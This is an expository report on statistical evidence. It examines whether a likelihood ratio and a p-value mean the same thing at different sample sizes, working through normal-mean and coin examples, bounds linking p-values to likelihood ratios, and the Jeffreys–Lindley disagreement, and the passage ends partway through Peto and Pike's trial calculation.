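# Sample size and the meaning of likelihood ratios and p-values

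## The question and the terms it uses

Statisticians use measures of evidence to express in a single number how strongly a set of data bears on a hypothesis. The best known is the p-value, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900 and Ronald Fisher made popular in the 1920s and 1930s. Researchers in many fields still report it as the main result of a statistical test. Two rival measures, the likelihood ratio and the Bayes factor, have had defenders for decades. One of the defenders' standing complaints is that the strength of evidence represented by a p-value of 0.05 depends on the sample size, whereas a likelihood ratio of 8 is equally strong evidence whether it comes from 20 patients or 2,000.

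In two imaginary trials, doctors give patients a drug and record how much their condition changes. One trial has 20 patients, the other has 2,000, and the result in both is p = 0.05. Is the evidence against the hypothesis that the drug does nothing equally strong in both?

People have conflicting intuitions about how sample size affects the meaning of a p-value. D'Agostino McGowan (2018), in *p-value thoughts*, describes a Twitter poll she ran about a small and a large study with the same p-value. About three quarters of voters found the large study more convincing. She would have picked the small one, because a small study needs a larger observed effect to reach the same p-value. She later decided that the voters might have had a different situation in mind. If the two studies test different drugs on the same kind of patient, the small study points to the more powerful drug. If they test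 the same drug and give different estimates of how well it works, she too would trust the large one. "Convincing" covers both judgments, but neither is quite a judgment about the strength of the evidence against the claim of no effect, which needs more exact terms.

### P-values, likelihoods and odds

A p-value is calculated under one hypothesis, usually the null hypothesis (H0) that there is no effect. It is the probability, if H0 is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets two heads, an example Vieland (2016) uses in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* to explain likelihoods. Here H0 is that the coin is fair. The results at least as far from five heads as this one are zero, one, two, eight, nine and ten heads. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives one of these results, which is 0.11. This p-value is two-sided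 because it counts departures in both directions, and this report concerns two-sided p-values throughout.

Only one of those six results happened, and likelihoods use only that one. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true (or something proportional to that probability, since constants cancel in a ratio). It is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, a confusion that Goodman (1993) warns against in *p Values, Hypothesis Tests, and Likelihood*. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.2, a particular sequence with two heads and eight tails has probability 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.0067. If the coin is fair, the same sequence has probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The first divided by the second is 6.9, which is the likelihood ratio (LR) for "0.2" over "fair". An LR is the probability of the observed data under an alternative hypothesis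 H1, divided by their probability under H0. For measurements on a continuous scale, probability densities take the place of probabilities. Large values of this ratio count against H0, but some authors put H0 on top, so that small values count against it.

Both hypotheses in that ratio are simple, meaning that each fixes the probability of every possible outcome. "The coin is biased towards tails" is composite because it allows any chance of heads below 0.5, so it gives no definite probability for two heads in ten. One solution is to use the best-fitting value within each composite hypothesis, which gives a maximised likelihood ratio. For the biased coin, the best-fitting value is 0.2 and the ratio is again 6.9.

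The other way is to average. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which the likelihood of each composite hypothesis is averaged over a prior distribution. This distribution is a set of weights on the hypothesis's possible parameter values, which the analyst chooses before seeing the data. Suppose H1 allows two values, 0.1 and 0.2, whose separate likelihood ratios against a fair coin are 4.4 and 6.9. For the same data, the Bayes factor is 5.6 with equal weights and 4.7 with nine tenths of the weight on 0.1. When both hypotheses are simple, there is nothing to average, so the Bayes factor equals the likelihood ratio.

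Either number has a direct use in Bayes' theorem, which in this form is a single multiplication. Prior odds are the odds of H1 against H0 before the data, posterior odds are the odds after, and

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Suppose a diagnostic test comes back positive for 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of disease. If one person in a hundred has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 8 to 99, a probability of about 7%. The result is evidence of disease, even though the patient probably does not have it. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the result multiplies the prior odds. It does not depend on those odds, so people with quite different prior odds can agree on it.

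### The law of likelihood

A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, but treating it as the strength of the evidence requires a further principle, usually the law of likelihood. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the law its name in 1965, and the statistician Richard Royall based his account of evidence on it. The law says first that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first hypothesis, and second that the size of the likelihood ratio measures how strong that support is. *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence*, which criticises the law from the side of significance testing, credits Royall with the wording in which the ratio "measures the strength" of the evidence. In Vieland's paraphrase, Hacking's law contains only the first part. A claim about sample size needs the second part, because we can know that two studies both favour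 H1 without knowing whether they favour it equally.

Not everyone accepts the law of likelihood, even as a starting point. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a blog post written from the error-statistical side, discusses Royall's diagnostic test example. Royall calls it "simply and unequivocally wrong" to read a positive result as evidence that the patient is free of the disease, however low the posterior probability of disease may be. According to the post, the only reason he can give is that such a reading violates the law. This is a fair criticism of his argument, which appeals to the principle in question, but it is less damaging to the principle itself. Hardly anyone would want to read the positive result the other way, and a rule can be reasonable without being proved from a more basic one.

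### The standard example

The following example can be computed by hand and shows most of what goes wrong. Suppose we take n independent measurements from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 under H0 and 0.5 under H1, so both are simple hypotheses. Let m be the sample mean and z = m√n. If H0 is true, z follows the standard normal distribution for every n, so a two-sided p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to z = ±1.96.

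The likelihood ratio takes two steps. A single measurement x has density proportional to exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2) under H1 and to exp(−x²/2) under H0, and the ratio of these simplifies to exp(x/2 − 1/8). Independent measurements multiply, so all n together give

LR = exp(n(m/2 − 1/8)) = exp(z√n/2 − n/8).

We can apply this setup to the two drug trials by treating each patient's improvement as one measurement and taking both results to be positive. The trial with 20 patients has p = 0.05 if its sample mean is 1.96/√20, or 0.44. The trial with 2,000 patients needs a sample mean of only 0.044, a tenth of that. D'Agostino McGowan prefers the small study because of this difference. For the small trial, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.6 in favour of H1.

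Sample size appears in the formula for the likelihood ratio and is also used to calculate z, so it goes into both measures. That doesn't answer the question of whether someone who has the finished likelihood ratio or p-value still needs to know how large the study was.

### Same score, same evidence

*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, *Synthese*, 2026) collects 21 criteria that different schools have proposed for a measure of evidence, in order to assess a newer measure, the e-value, which one can read as the payoff of a bet against H0. One criterion is sample size invariance, which requires that a given value of the measure correspond to the same strength of evidence regardless of sample size. The paper's slogan for this is "same score, same evidence". For example, a value x obtained from 20 observations should be comparable to the same x obtained from 200. The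 definition also covers other features of how a study gathers its data, such as its sampling plan, but sample size is the part that has caused most of the argument over p-values.

Chugg and colleagues attribute the criterion to Bayesians and to likelihoodists, who also want to compare hypotheses but prefer a measure of evidence that doesn't need prior distributions. They cite Royall's 1986 paper on sample size and significance tests, a 2007 paper by Wagenmakers, and Goodman and Royall's *Evidence and scientific research* (1988). The last contains the boldest statement of the claim, that the likelihood ratio "has the same meaning in trials of different designs and sizes".

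That list of supporters omits the third large tradition, which descends from Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson and judges a statistical method by how often it would lead its users astray. Many people in this error-probability tradition do not regard the p-value as a measure of evidence. Goodman's history of the subject explains how that came about. Fisher meant the p-value as evidence, to be weighed informally in a single experiment together with whatever else was known. Neyman and Pearson instead offered a rule for choosing between two hypotheses, with error rates fixed in advance. They promised that "in the long run of experience, we shall not often be wrong". Under their rule, a researcher reported only whether the result fell inside the rejection region, not where it fell, and the rule did not measure the strength of the evidence in any one case. Textbooks later merged the two procedures,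 and the p-value came to serve as both an error rate and a measure of evidence.

The criticism that p-values lack sample size invariance does not apply to a strict follower of Neyman and Pearson, as Chugg and colleagues concede. They invite such readers to treat the verdict on p-values as describing what the p-value would deliver "were it forced into evidential service". But Arno, Blackmore and colleagues (2026), in *p‐Values Are Not Evidence*, reviewed 130 papers in ecology and related fields, published in 1999, 2009 and 2019, and concluded that authors in these fields widely present p-values as a measure of evidence. The criticism applies to that practice, whatever the founders of the theory intended.

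### A weak and a strong reading

The usual defence of the likelihood ratio shifts between two different ideas, which should have different names. Chugg and colleagues define invariance in terms of strength, but they explain why likelihood ratios have it in terms of wording. They correctly point out that a ratio of c means that the data are c times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, and that this statement does not mention the sample size.

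On the weak reading, a measure is invariant if the sentence that explains what its value means contains no reference to the sample size, n.

Under the strong reading, a measure passes if a given value has the same strength as evidence at every sample size, meaning that it shifts the odds between the same two hypotheses by the same factor. For example, if someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 for H1 and learns the measure's value, that value should lead to the same posterior odds whether the study had 20 patients or 2,000.

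The p-value passes the weak test. Its definition, "the probability, if H0 is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed", does not include n either. At every sample size, if H0 is true, the p-value falls at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. In the standard example the figure is exactly 5%, for 20 measurements or for 2,000, because z has the same distribution under H0 in both cases. *Likelihood Ratio Test and the Evidential Approach for 2 × 2 Tables* favors likelihood, but it also says that significance tests in general have a constant rate of false alarms, irrespective of sample size. So if people meant only the weak reading, both measures would pass and the complaint against p-values would fail.

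Goodman shows why a 5% error rate that holds at every sample size does not determine how much evidence a single p-value provides. The 5% applies to the whole set of results with p at or below 0.05, while a reader who sees "p = 0.05" knows that the result lies on the very edge of that set. He compares reporting only the range to a school describing a student ranked 15th out of 100 as "within the top 15 percent", even though the exact rank is known. If H1 is an effect that the test had a 90% chance of detecting, learning only that p is at or below 0.05 gives a likelihood ratio of more than 30 in favour of H1, while learning that p equals 0.05 gives about 3.

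The dispute is therefore about the strong reading. Likelihood ratios between simple hypotheses satisfy it, as a short argument from Bayes' theorem shows. The strong reading is awkward to apply to p-values because it concerns the odds between two hypotheses and a p-value involves only H0, so someone has to supply an H1. A defender of p-values can object, with some justification, that this judges p-values by a rival standard, since error-probability statisticians want to be able to count evidence against a single hypothesis and likelihoodists deny that this makes sense. But anyone who rejects every comparison with an alternative must still explain what it would mean for two p-values to be equally strong evidence, and the constant error rate does not explain this.

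The words "the same two hypotheses" matter because a likelihood ratio may not mean the same thing in different problems. In 1972 Hacking imagined one likelihood ratio turning up in two unrelated problems, with different hypotheses and different models, and wrote that he knew of no compelling argument that it "means the same" in both. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, whose book Hacking was reviewing, had already disclaimed such comparisons. According to Vieland, Royall is the only author who defends them, and she thinks his arguments fail. She sees this as a calibration problem, like reading temperature off the volume of a column of mercury without knowing the pressure. A Bayesian can reply that a ratio of 8 multiplies the odds by 8 whatever the hypotheses are about, but Hacking doubted that an equal multiplication of odds is an equal amount of evidence. The strong reading does not depend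 on the answer, because it keeps the pair of hypotheses fixed and changes only the number of observations.

### Two properties that invariance does not include

The strong reading allows the likelihood ratio to change as data come in. In the standard example, a new measurement of 1 multiplies the ratio by 1.45, and a new measurement of 0 multiplies it by 0.88. A trial with a ratio of 8 after 20 patients may have a ratio of 3 or 500 after 40. Invariance means that if a study of 20 patients and a study of 2,000 both end with a ratio of 8, the two results are equally strong evidence. It does not imply that the second study is likely to end near 8.

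Chugg and colleagues list consistency as a separate property from invariance. A measure is consistent if, as the sample grows, it tends to infinity when H1 is true and to zero when H0 is true. A measure can have either property without the other. A statistic that always equals 1 is invariant, since it shifts the odds by a factor of 1 at every sample size, but it is not consistent. Multiplying the likelihood ratio in the standard example by n gives a measure that is consistent but not invariant. It still tends to infinity under H1 and to zero under H0, because the likelihood ratio changes so much faster than n does. But a value of 8 now corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.4 when n is 20, which is faint support for H0, and 0.004 when n is 2,000, which is overwhelming support for it.

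P-values are not consistent. In the standard example, if H0 is true, the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, even with 2,000 patients. This criticism is familiar and sound, but it is separate from the one about sample size invariance, and it does not show that a p-value of 0.05 has a different meaning in a small trial than in a large one.

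## Why a likelihood ratio means the same at every sample size

Goodman and Royall thought that both sides in the medical journals' debate over p-values lacked a concept of evidence and a way to measure it. They proposed measuring it with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Goodman later defined statistical evidence as the relative support that data give to two hypotheses. A p-value does not fit this definition because it involves only one hypothesis.

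By Bayes' theorem, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, as defined above. The prior odds are set before the study, so the data, including the sample size, can affect the posterior odds only through the ratio. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 4 for H1 and learns that the ratio is 8 ends with odds of 2 to 1, whether the study had 20 patients or 2,000.

The size of a trial might itself be evidence about the drug. If companies run 2,000-patient trials only for drugs that did well in earlier tests, news of a large trial should raise our odds that the drug works before we see any results. That information belongs in the prior odds, and results with a likelihood ratio of 8 still multiply those odds by 8.

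### Learning the sample size after the ratio

We applied Bayes' theorem above from the perspective of someone who has the data, but readers of a published study often have only the reported likelihood ratio. The following proof shows that a bare "LR = 8" is equally strong evidence whether the study was large or small.

Fix a sample size n and a number k, and take all the possible data sets of that size whose likelihood ratio is exactly k. Each of them is k times as probable under H1 as under H0, because that is what a ratio of k means. Adding up their probabilities gives a total under H1 that is k times the total under H0:

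P(LR = k, if H1 is true) = k × P(LR = k, if H0 is true).

For continuous measurements, the same holds with densities. The equation is true for each n separately, so the report "the ratio was 8, from 20 patients" is 8 times as probable under H1 as under H0, and the same is true if the report says 2,000 patients. A reader who learns the ratio first and the sample size afterwards has no reason to update the odds again. The proof also works if the researchers decided when to stop by looking at the data so far, because every data set in the sum still has the same factor k.

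If a coin's chance of heads is 2/3 under H1 and 1/3 under H0, each head doubles the likelihood ratio and each tail halves it. The ratio is therefore 8 after any number of tosses that gives three more heads than tails.

| Tosses | Result that gives LR = 8 | Probability under H1 | Probability under H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 heads | 29.6% | 3.7% |
| 9 | 6 heads, 3 tails | 27.3% | 3.4% |
| 101 | 52 heads, 49 tails | 0.056% | 0.007% |

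A likelihood ratio of exactly 8 is rare in 101 tosses under both hypotheses, but it is still 8 times as probable under the first as under the second.

Speaker recognition engineers call this result "the LR of the LR is the LR". Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, prove it for systems that judge whether two recordings come from the same person. Work on speaker recognition popularized the idea, but *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) traces it to Birdsall's 1966 work on signal detection. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer also show that if the logarithm of the ratio has a normal distribution under one of the hypotheses, it must be normal under the other, with the same variance and the opposite mean. The variance must also be twice the size of the mean.

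The standard example has exactly this form. The logarithm of the ratio is z√n/2 − n/8. Its mean is −n/8 under H0 and n/8 under H1, and its variance is n/4 under both. The two bell curves therefore move apart and spread out as n grows. At any point x, the height of the H1 curve divided by the height of the H0 curve is

exp(2 × (n/8) × x ÷ (n/4)) = exp(x).

The sample size cancels, so if we know only that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is x, the evidence is exp(x), which is the ratio itself. The general identity also implies that the average likelihood ratio under H0 is 1 at every sample size. This property makes a likelihood ratio an e-value.

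### Combining studies of different sizes

Likelihood ratios from independent studies multiply. This is Bayes' theorem applied twice, with the posterior odds from one study serving as the prior odds for the next. In the standard example, a study of 16 measurements and a study of 400 each have a ratio of 8. Together they give 64, the same ratio we get by pooling all 416 measurements. We don't have to give the larger study more weight, as we would if we were averaging the two estimates of the mean, because its extra measurements could already move its ratio further from 1.

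In an example from Chugg and colleagues, one group analyses a batch of patients, and another group collects a new batch, perhaps because the first results looked promising. Each group reports its own number, and a meta-analyst multiplies them. P-values cannot simply be multiplied. If H0 is true, the product of two independent p-values is 0.0025 or less about 1.7% of the time, so two results of p = 0.05 do not give a combined p-value of 0.0025.

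The multiplication requires that the studies are independent once we fix the hypothesis, so two papers about the same patients don't count twice, and that both hypotheses are simple. Vieland points out that maximised likelihood ratios do not multiply, because the best-fitting value for the combined data usually differs from the best-fitting value for each part. Suppose a coin gives two heads in ten tosses and then four in another ten, and we compare "biased towards tails" with "fair". The maximised ratios are 6.9 and 1.2. Both favour bias, yet the maximised ratio for all twenty tosses is 5.2, less than for the first ten alone. Vieland objects that evidence shouldn't behave this way, since a blood type match that follows a DNA match doesn't weaken the case against a defendant.

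If we instead compare a chance of heads of 0.2 with a fair coin, the ratios are 6.9 and 0.43. Their product is 3.0, which is also the ratio for all twenty tosses. The total falls here too, but it should, because four heads in ten are more probable with a fair coin than with one that lands heads a fifth of the time.

### How much is 8?

A likelihood ratio of 8 is equally strong evidence at every sample size, but we still need a way to judge how strong that is. Royall compared it to drawing balls from an urn, a comparison that Dudbridge (2022) describes and criticises in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*. Each ball is put back before the next draw. One hypothesis is that all the balls are black, and the other is that half are black and half are white. A black ball has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so each black ball drawn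 doubles the ratio. Three in a row give 8, which Royall called "fairly strong" evidence that all the balls are black, and five in a row give 32, which he called "strong".

Dudbridge sees no reason why the urn should have two colours, or why the second hypothesis should be an even split. These choices affect the comparison. If three quarters of the balls were black under the second hypothesis, seven black balls in a row would give a likelihood ratio of only 7.5. He adds that one white ball wipes out all the evidence before it, which rarely happens in real research. The urn is therefore a way to get a feel for the numbers, and that feel depends on which urn is used. The choice of urn doesn't affect the invariance, because a ratio of 8 multiplies the odds by 8 with any urn.

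Other authors have attached words to the numbers directly. Dudbridge compares Royall's labels with those of the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, the statisticians Kass and Raftery, and Goodman in a 1999 article on Bayes factors. (He slightly simplifies Goodman's labels for 20 and 100.)

| Author | Labels for the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Jeffreys | up to 3.2 "bare mention", up to 10 "substantial", up to 32 "strong", up to 100 "very strong", beyond that "decisive" |
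| Kass and Raftery | up to 3 "bare mention", up to 20 "positive", up to 150 "strong", beyond that "very strong" |
| Royall | 8 "fairly strong", 32 "strong" |
| Goodman | up to 5 "weak", 10 "moderate", 20 "strong", 100 "very strong" |

A ratio of 8 is thus "substantial", "positive", "fairly strong" or somewhere between "weak" and "moderate". None of these scales has separate labels for large studies. Dudbridge notes that each scale's author relied on personal experience. He also suspects that the words will not keep their meaning, because all four scales predate the recent growth in large data sets and what seemed strong then may not seem strong now. If he is right, the amount of data people are used to may change what they call a ratio of 8, but it doesn't change the ratio's effect on the odds.

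His own proposal replaces adjectives with a unit of evidence, defined as a likelihood ratio of 3.73, which is enough to raise a probability from 50% to 79%. He chose 79% because that is where the effect of further evidence on the probability falls off most sharply. Two units correspond to a ratio of 13.9 and three to a ratio of 52, so a ratio of 8 is about 1.6 units. He admits that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but the scale has the advantage that its unit comes from the shape of Bayes' theorem rather than from anyone's sense of what "strong" means.

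### Sixteen measurements and four hundred

The standard example includes a case where it is hard to believe that a likelihood ratio means the same at every sample size. The ratio is 1 when the sample mean is 0.25, halfway between the two hypothesized means. It is 8 when the measurements add up to 4.16 more than they would at that halfway point. With 16 measurements, the total is then 8.16, compared with 4 at the halfway point. With 400, it is 104.16, compared with 100.

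| | 16 measurements | 400 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Likelihood ratio, mean 0.5 over mean 0 | 8 | 8 |
| p-value for "the mean is 0" | 0.04 | 0.0000002 |
| p-value for "the mean is 0.5" | 0.97 | 0.000002 |

In the small study, H1 fits almost perfectly. In the large one, the sample mean is about five standard errors from both 0 and 0.5 (a standard error is the standard deviation of the sample mean, here 1/√n). With 400 measurements, we would expect the logarithm of the ratio to be near 50 if H1 were true and near −50 if H0 were true, but it is 2.1. It seems absurd to say that the two studies provide equally strong evidence for H1, when the natural conclusion from the second is that both hypotheses are wrong.

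That conclusion is reasonable, but it involves a third hypothesis. Suppose we had given a mean of 0.25 a prior probability of one in a thousand and divided the rest equally between 0 and 0.5. The probability of 0.25 would still be about one in a thousand after the small study and 99.4% after the large one. Yet the odds of 0.5 against 0 would be 8 to 1 after either study, and the likelihood ratio describes only that comparison.

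This reply works if we take evidence to be comparative. A critic who thinks that data can count for or against H1 without comparing it to another hypothesis will say that the large study counts heavily against H1, and that the ratio doesn't show this.

A likelihoodist can answer that the ratio only compares two named hypotheses and does not test whether either is adequate. But a researcher who reports only "LR = 8" from the 400 measurements has left out the most important fact about them, which is that they fit neither hypothesis well. The tiny p-values show this, but only if someone calculates one for each hypothesis. A reader who saw only the first p-value would probably take it as strong support for a mean of 0.5.

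An example from Chugg and colleagues shows how much "evidence against H0" can differ from "evidence for H1". If a compression program such as zip can shorten a string of bits, the bits are probably not the result of fair coin flips. Each bit saved doubles the likelihood ratio against fair coin flips, so saving ten bits gives a ratio of about 1,000. H1, the hypothesis in the numerator, is a complicated distribution implied by the program's code, and nobody believes that it generated the string. The ratio still correctly compares the two distributions, but only the failure of H0 is of interest.

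### The same two hypotheses

A likelihood ratio means the same at every sample size as long as the two hypotheses stay the same, but it is easy to change them without noticing. Researchers usually plan large trials to detect small effects. If a small trial compares a mean of 0.5 with 0 and a large one compares 0.1 with 0, a ratio of 8 in each trial multiplies the odds of a different claim. H1 also changes with sample size in Goodman's own illustration, because it is the effect that the test had a 90% chance of detecting. In the standard example, that effect is a mean of 0.81 for 16 measurements and 0.16 for 400. When H1 is composite, the prior over its parameter values has to stay the same too.

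The pair of hypotheses can also change after the data come in. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), on the blog Error Statistics, discusses an example that Royall also used. Someone shuffles a deck, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. This result is 52 times as likely if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds as it is if the deck is normal. Any other card would have favored some other trick deck by the same factor, so it seems we will always find strong evidence against a normal deck. Royall accepted the factor of 52 and appealed to prior beliefs to explain why we don't end up believing in trick decks, which the post regards as avoiding the problem.

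As in the proof about reported ratios, we can compare the probability of the report under each deck. If we name the ace of diamonds before drawing, we are certain to report a ratio of 52 with a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds, and have a 1/52 probability of reporting it with a normal deck. The report itself therefore has a likelihood ratio of 52. If we name the trick deck after seeing the card, we report 52 every time with either kind of deck, so the report is no evidence for either. Royall is right about the specific pair of hypotheses, but the critics are right that a reader needs to know how the researcher chose it. "Some trick deck" is a composite hypothesis, and if we average over all 52 trick decks equally, its likelihood ratio against a normal deck is 1.

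### When the model is wrong

The proof also assumes that the probabilities in the ratio are the correct ones for each hypothesis. Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, call a model misspecified if, even with the best choice of parameters, its distribution differs in any way from the one that generates the data. They list causes such as missing or irrelevant covariates and a wrong description of the errors.

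When neither model is true, the likelihood ratio increasingly tends to favour the model closer to the truth as observations accumulate. A model's distance from the truth is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the true density divided by the model's density. With n independent observations, the logarithm of the ratio is approximately normal, and its mean is n times the difference between the two models' distances. If the true mean in the standard example is 0.26, the mean of the log ratio moves by 0.005 per measurement in favour of H1. The chance that the ratio favours H1 is 58% after 400 measurements and 98% after 40,000.

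Dennis and colleagues count this as an advantage over hypothesis tests, whose false alarm rate under misspecification can rise with the sample size and even approach 1. It is an advantage if the aim is to find the better of two imperfect models, but it doesn't mean that a given ratio keeps the same meaning as the sample size changes. If the true mean is 0.25, both hypotheses are equally wrong, and a ratio of 8 or more in favour of H1 occurs 15% of the time with 16 measurements and 42% of the time with 400.

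Ignoring correlation between measurements distorts the ratio more directly. Suppose that patients in a trial share a hospital, so that any two of their measurements have a correlation of 0.01, which is small enough to escape notice. If the analyst treats the measurements as independent, the correct logarithm of the ratio is the reported one divided by 1 + 0.01(n − 1). A reported ratio of 8 should then be 6.1 with 16 patients and only 1.5 with 400, so the same reported ratio means different things at different sample sizes.

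A likelihood ratio can misstate the strength of the evidence and still mean the same at every sample size. If the true standard deviation is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, a reported ratio of 8 should be 1.7, whatever the sample size. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022), a forensic paper, discusses a model that would be well calibrated if all its ratios were ten times smaller. Such a model can still separate the hypotheses, but a reported 80 should be 8. The paper calls these numbers "scores" to warn readers against taking them at face value.

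Speaker recognition researchers can check for such errors because they have large collections of recordings and know who is speaking in each. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer compare the ratio a system reports with how often that ratio occurs for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. They tested one calibration method on about ten million comparisons, with speech ranging from five seconds to a full conversation. Its average error score was 0.375, compared with about 0.370 for perfect calibration of the same system. Readers of a drug trial can seldom do this, because there is no collection of thousands of comparable trials in which we know whether the drug worked. They have to judge the model in other ways, such as checking how the researchers recruited the patients and whether the measurements look independent.

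## How the evidence behind a fixed p-value changes with sample size

In the standard example, z alone determines the p-value, while z and n together determine the likelihood ratio. We can therefore hold the p-value at 0.05, let the study grow, and calculate what happens to the likelihood ratio. This is easiest if we measure the gap between the two hypotheses in standard errors. The gap is 0.5 and a standard error is 1/√n, so the gap is D = 0.5√n standard errors. The earlier formula, LR = exp(z√n/2 − n/8), then becomes

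ln LR = Dz − D²/2,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A positive result with p = 0.05 has z = 1.96 at every sample size.

| Measurements | D | Sample mean that gives p = 0.05 | LR, mean 0.5 over mean 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.980 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.490 | 6.8 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.327 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.245 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.196 | 0.07 |

A result with p = 0.05 favours a mean of 0.5 over a mean of 0 by almost 7 to 1 when there are 16 measurements, but favours a mean of 0 by about 15 to 1 when there are 100. Sample size can therefore change which mean the evidence favours as well as how strongly, so the p-value fails the strong reading of invariance.

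The likelihood ratio rises and then falls because the H1 curve moves as n grows. If H0 is true, z follows a bell curve centred on 0, whose height at 1.96 is 0.058 whatever the sample size. If H1 is true, z follows a bell curve of the same shape centred on D, which increases with n. With 4 measurements, this curve peaks at 1, below 1.96. With about 15, it peaks at 1.96, so D = z and the ratio is at its highest. With more measurements, the curve's height at 1.96 drops. At D = 2z, or about 61 measurements, 1.96 lies midway between the two peaks and the ratio is 1. In any larger study, a sample mean that just reaches p = 0.05 is closer to 0 than to 0.5.

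For the imaginary trial with 2,000 patients, the likelihood ratio in favour of H0 over an effect of 0.5 is a number with 90 digits. This ratio compares only those two effect sizes, so it doesn't show that the drug does nothing. The sample mean is 0.044, and a true mean of 0.044 explains the data 6.8 times as well as a true mean of 0.

The curve has the same shape for any other effect but covers a different range of sample sizes. If the mean under H1 is 0.1, the peak comes at 384 measurements and the reversal at about 1,540. As the sample grows from 16 to 100 measurements, the likelihood ratio behind p = 0.05 rises from 2.0 to 4.3 for a mean of 0.1 but falls from 6.8 to 0.07 for a mean of 0.5. So p = 0.05 can be stronger or weaker evidence in the larger of two studies, depending on the effect in H1.

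D also fixes the power of the test, which is the probability of reaching p ≤ 0.05 if H1 is true. The likelihood ratio peaks at a power of about 50% and drops to 1 at 97.5%. Researchers usually plan for a power of 80% or 90%, where p = 0.05 gives ratios of 4.8 and 3.0 for the effect they planned to detect. These figures hold at every sample size, because a researcher who plans a larger study with the same power is looking for a smaller effect. In that limited sense, p-values from studies with equal power are comparable, although the likelihood ratios concern different hypotheses.

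All these figures assume a positive z. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 can also come from z = −1.96. In that case, the data favour a mean of 0 over a mean of 0.5 at every sample size, by 12 to 1 with 4 measurements and by more in larger studies.

### A ceiling of about seven

The maximum of 6.8 does not depend on our choice of 0.5 as the alternative. For any mean under H1, the log likelihood ratio is Dz − D²/2, which reaches its maximum of z²/2 when D = z. The likelihood ratio for a simple alternative against H0 is therefore at most exp(z²/2), which is 6.8 when z is 1.96. A Bayes factor cannot exceed this limit either, because it is an average of likelihood ratios. In the standard example, p = 0.05 never corresponds to a likelihood ratio as high as 8, the value Royall called "fairly strong" evidence.

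Kager and Meester (2026), in *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities*, prove a similar bound for coin tosses. H0 fixes the coin's chance of heads, and u is the number of standard deviations by which the number of heads falls short of what H0 predicts. They show that the likelihood ratio for any alternative is at most exp(u²/2) times a correction factor, which approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows. The correction is needed because the number of heads is only approximately normally distributed.

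For a two-sided p-value of 0.05, u is 1.96, and it takes 23 tosses to bring the whole bound down to 7.5 if the coin is fair under H0. It takes 74 tosses if the chance of heads under H0 is 0.9, and 1,527 if it is 0.1. The last figure is so large because the number of heads has a lopsided distribution when heads are rare, which makes a large shortfall less probable than under a normal curve.

The theorem applies to p-values calculated from u and the normal curve. When there are few tosses, an exact p-value, which adds up the probabilities of individual outcomes, can accompany a larger likelihood ratio than a normal-curve p-value of the same size. For example, seven heads in 25 tosses of a supposedly fair coin have an exact two-sided p-value of 0.043, and these data are 12 times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.28 as if the coin is fair. With several hundred tosses, the discrepancy almost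 disappears.

Kager and Meester call a ratio of 7.5 "not convincing at all", a harsher label than Jeffreys's "substantial". Under either label, 7.5 is a best case, because a ratio near it requires an H1 value almost equal to the one that best fits the data. The maximum is much higher for smaller p-values, at about 28 for p = 0.01 and 224 for p = 0.001. At any fixed p-value, a larger sample can bring the likelihood ratio for a given effect arbitrarily close to zero, but it cannot raise the ratio above the maximum.

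### Stronger, weaker or equal

Statisticians have disagreed about whether the same p-value is stronger, weaker, or equally strong evidence in a larger study. Royall examined this disagreement in a 1986 article. D'Agostino McGowan, who read the article as a student, thought that it did not necessarily settle which study should be more convincing. But she concluded from it that p-values cannot measure evidence, because two studies with the same p-value convinced her to different degrees.

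In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976), a guide for organisers of clinical trials, Peto and Pike wrote that the same p-value is usually better evidence of a real difference between treatments if it comes from a large trial than from a small one. They treated trial size as a third criterion, independent of the p-value and the plausibility of the claim. Lindley had argued the opposite in 1957. Johnstone summarises Lindley's result in *Sample Size and the Strength of Evidence* (1990), writing that from a Bayesian standpoint, a given level of significance is weaker evidence against H0 the larger the sample. In a large enough sample, a result that is significant at 5% may even be strong evidence for H0, which is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Johnstone adds that this runs against the intuition of many applied researchers.

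Peto and Pike support their claim with a calculation that shows where the disagreement comes from. They imagine that the trials in progress around the world consist of 120 large ones, with about 250 deaths each, and 1,200 small ones, with about 25 deaths each. The new treatment prevents a third of deaths in 20 of the large trials and 200 of the small ones, so the prior odds of a real difference are 1 to 5 in both groups. A large trial has a 95% chance of detecting the difference, and a small one has a 25% chance. We should therefore expect 19 correct significant results and 5 false ones from the large trials, and 50 of each from the small trials.

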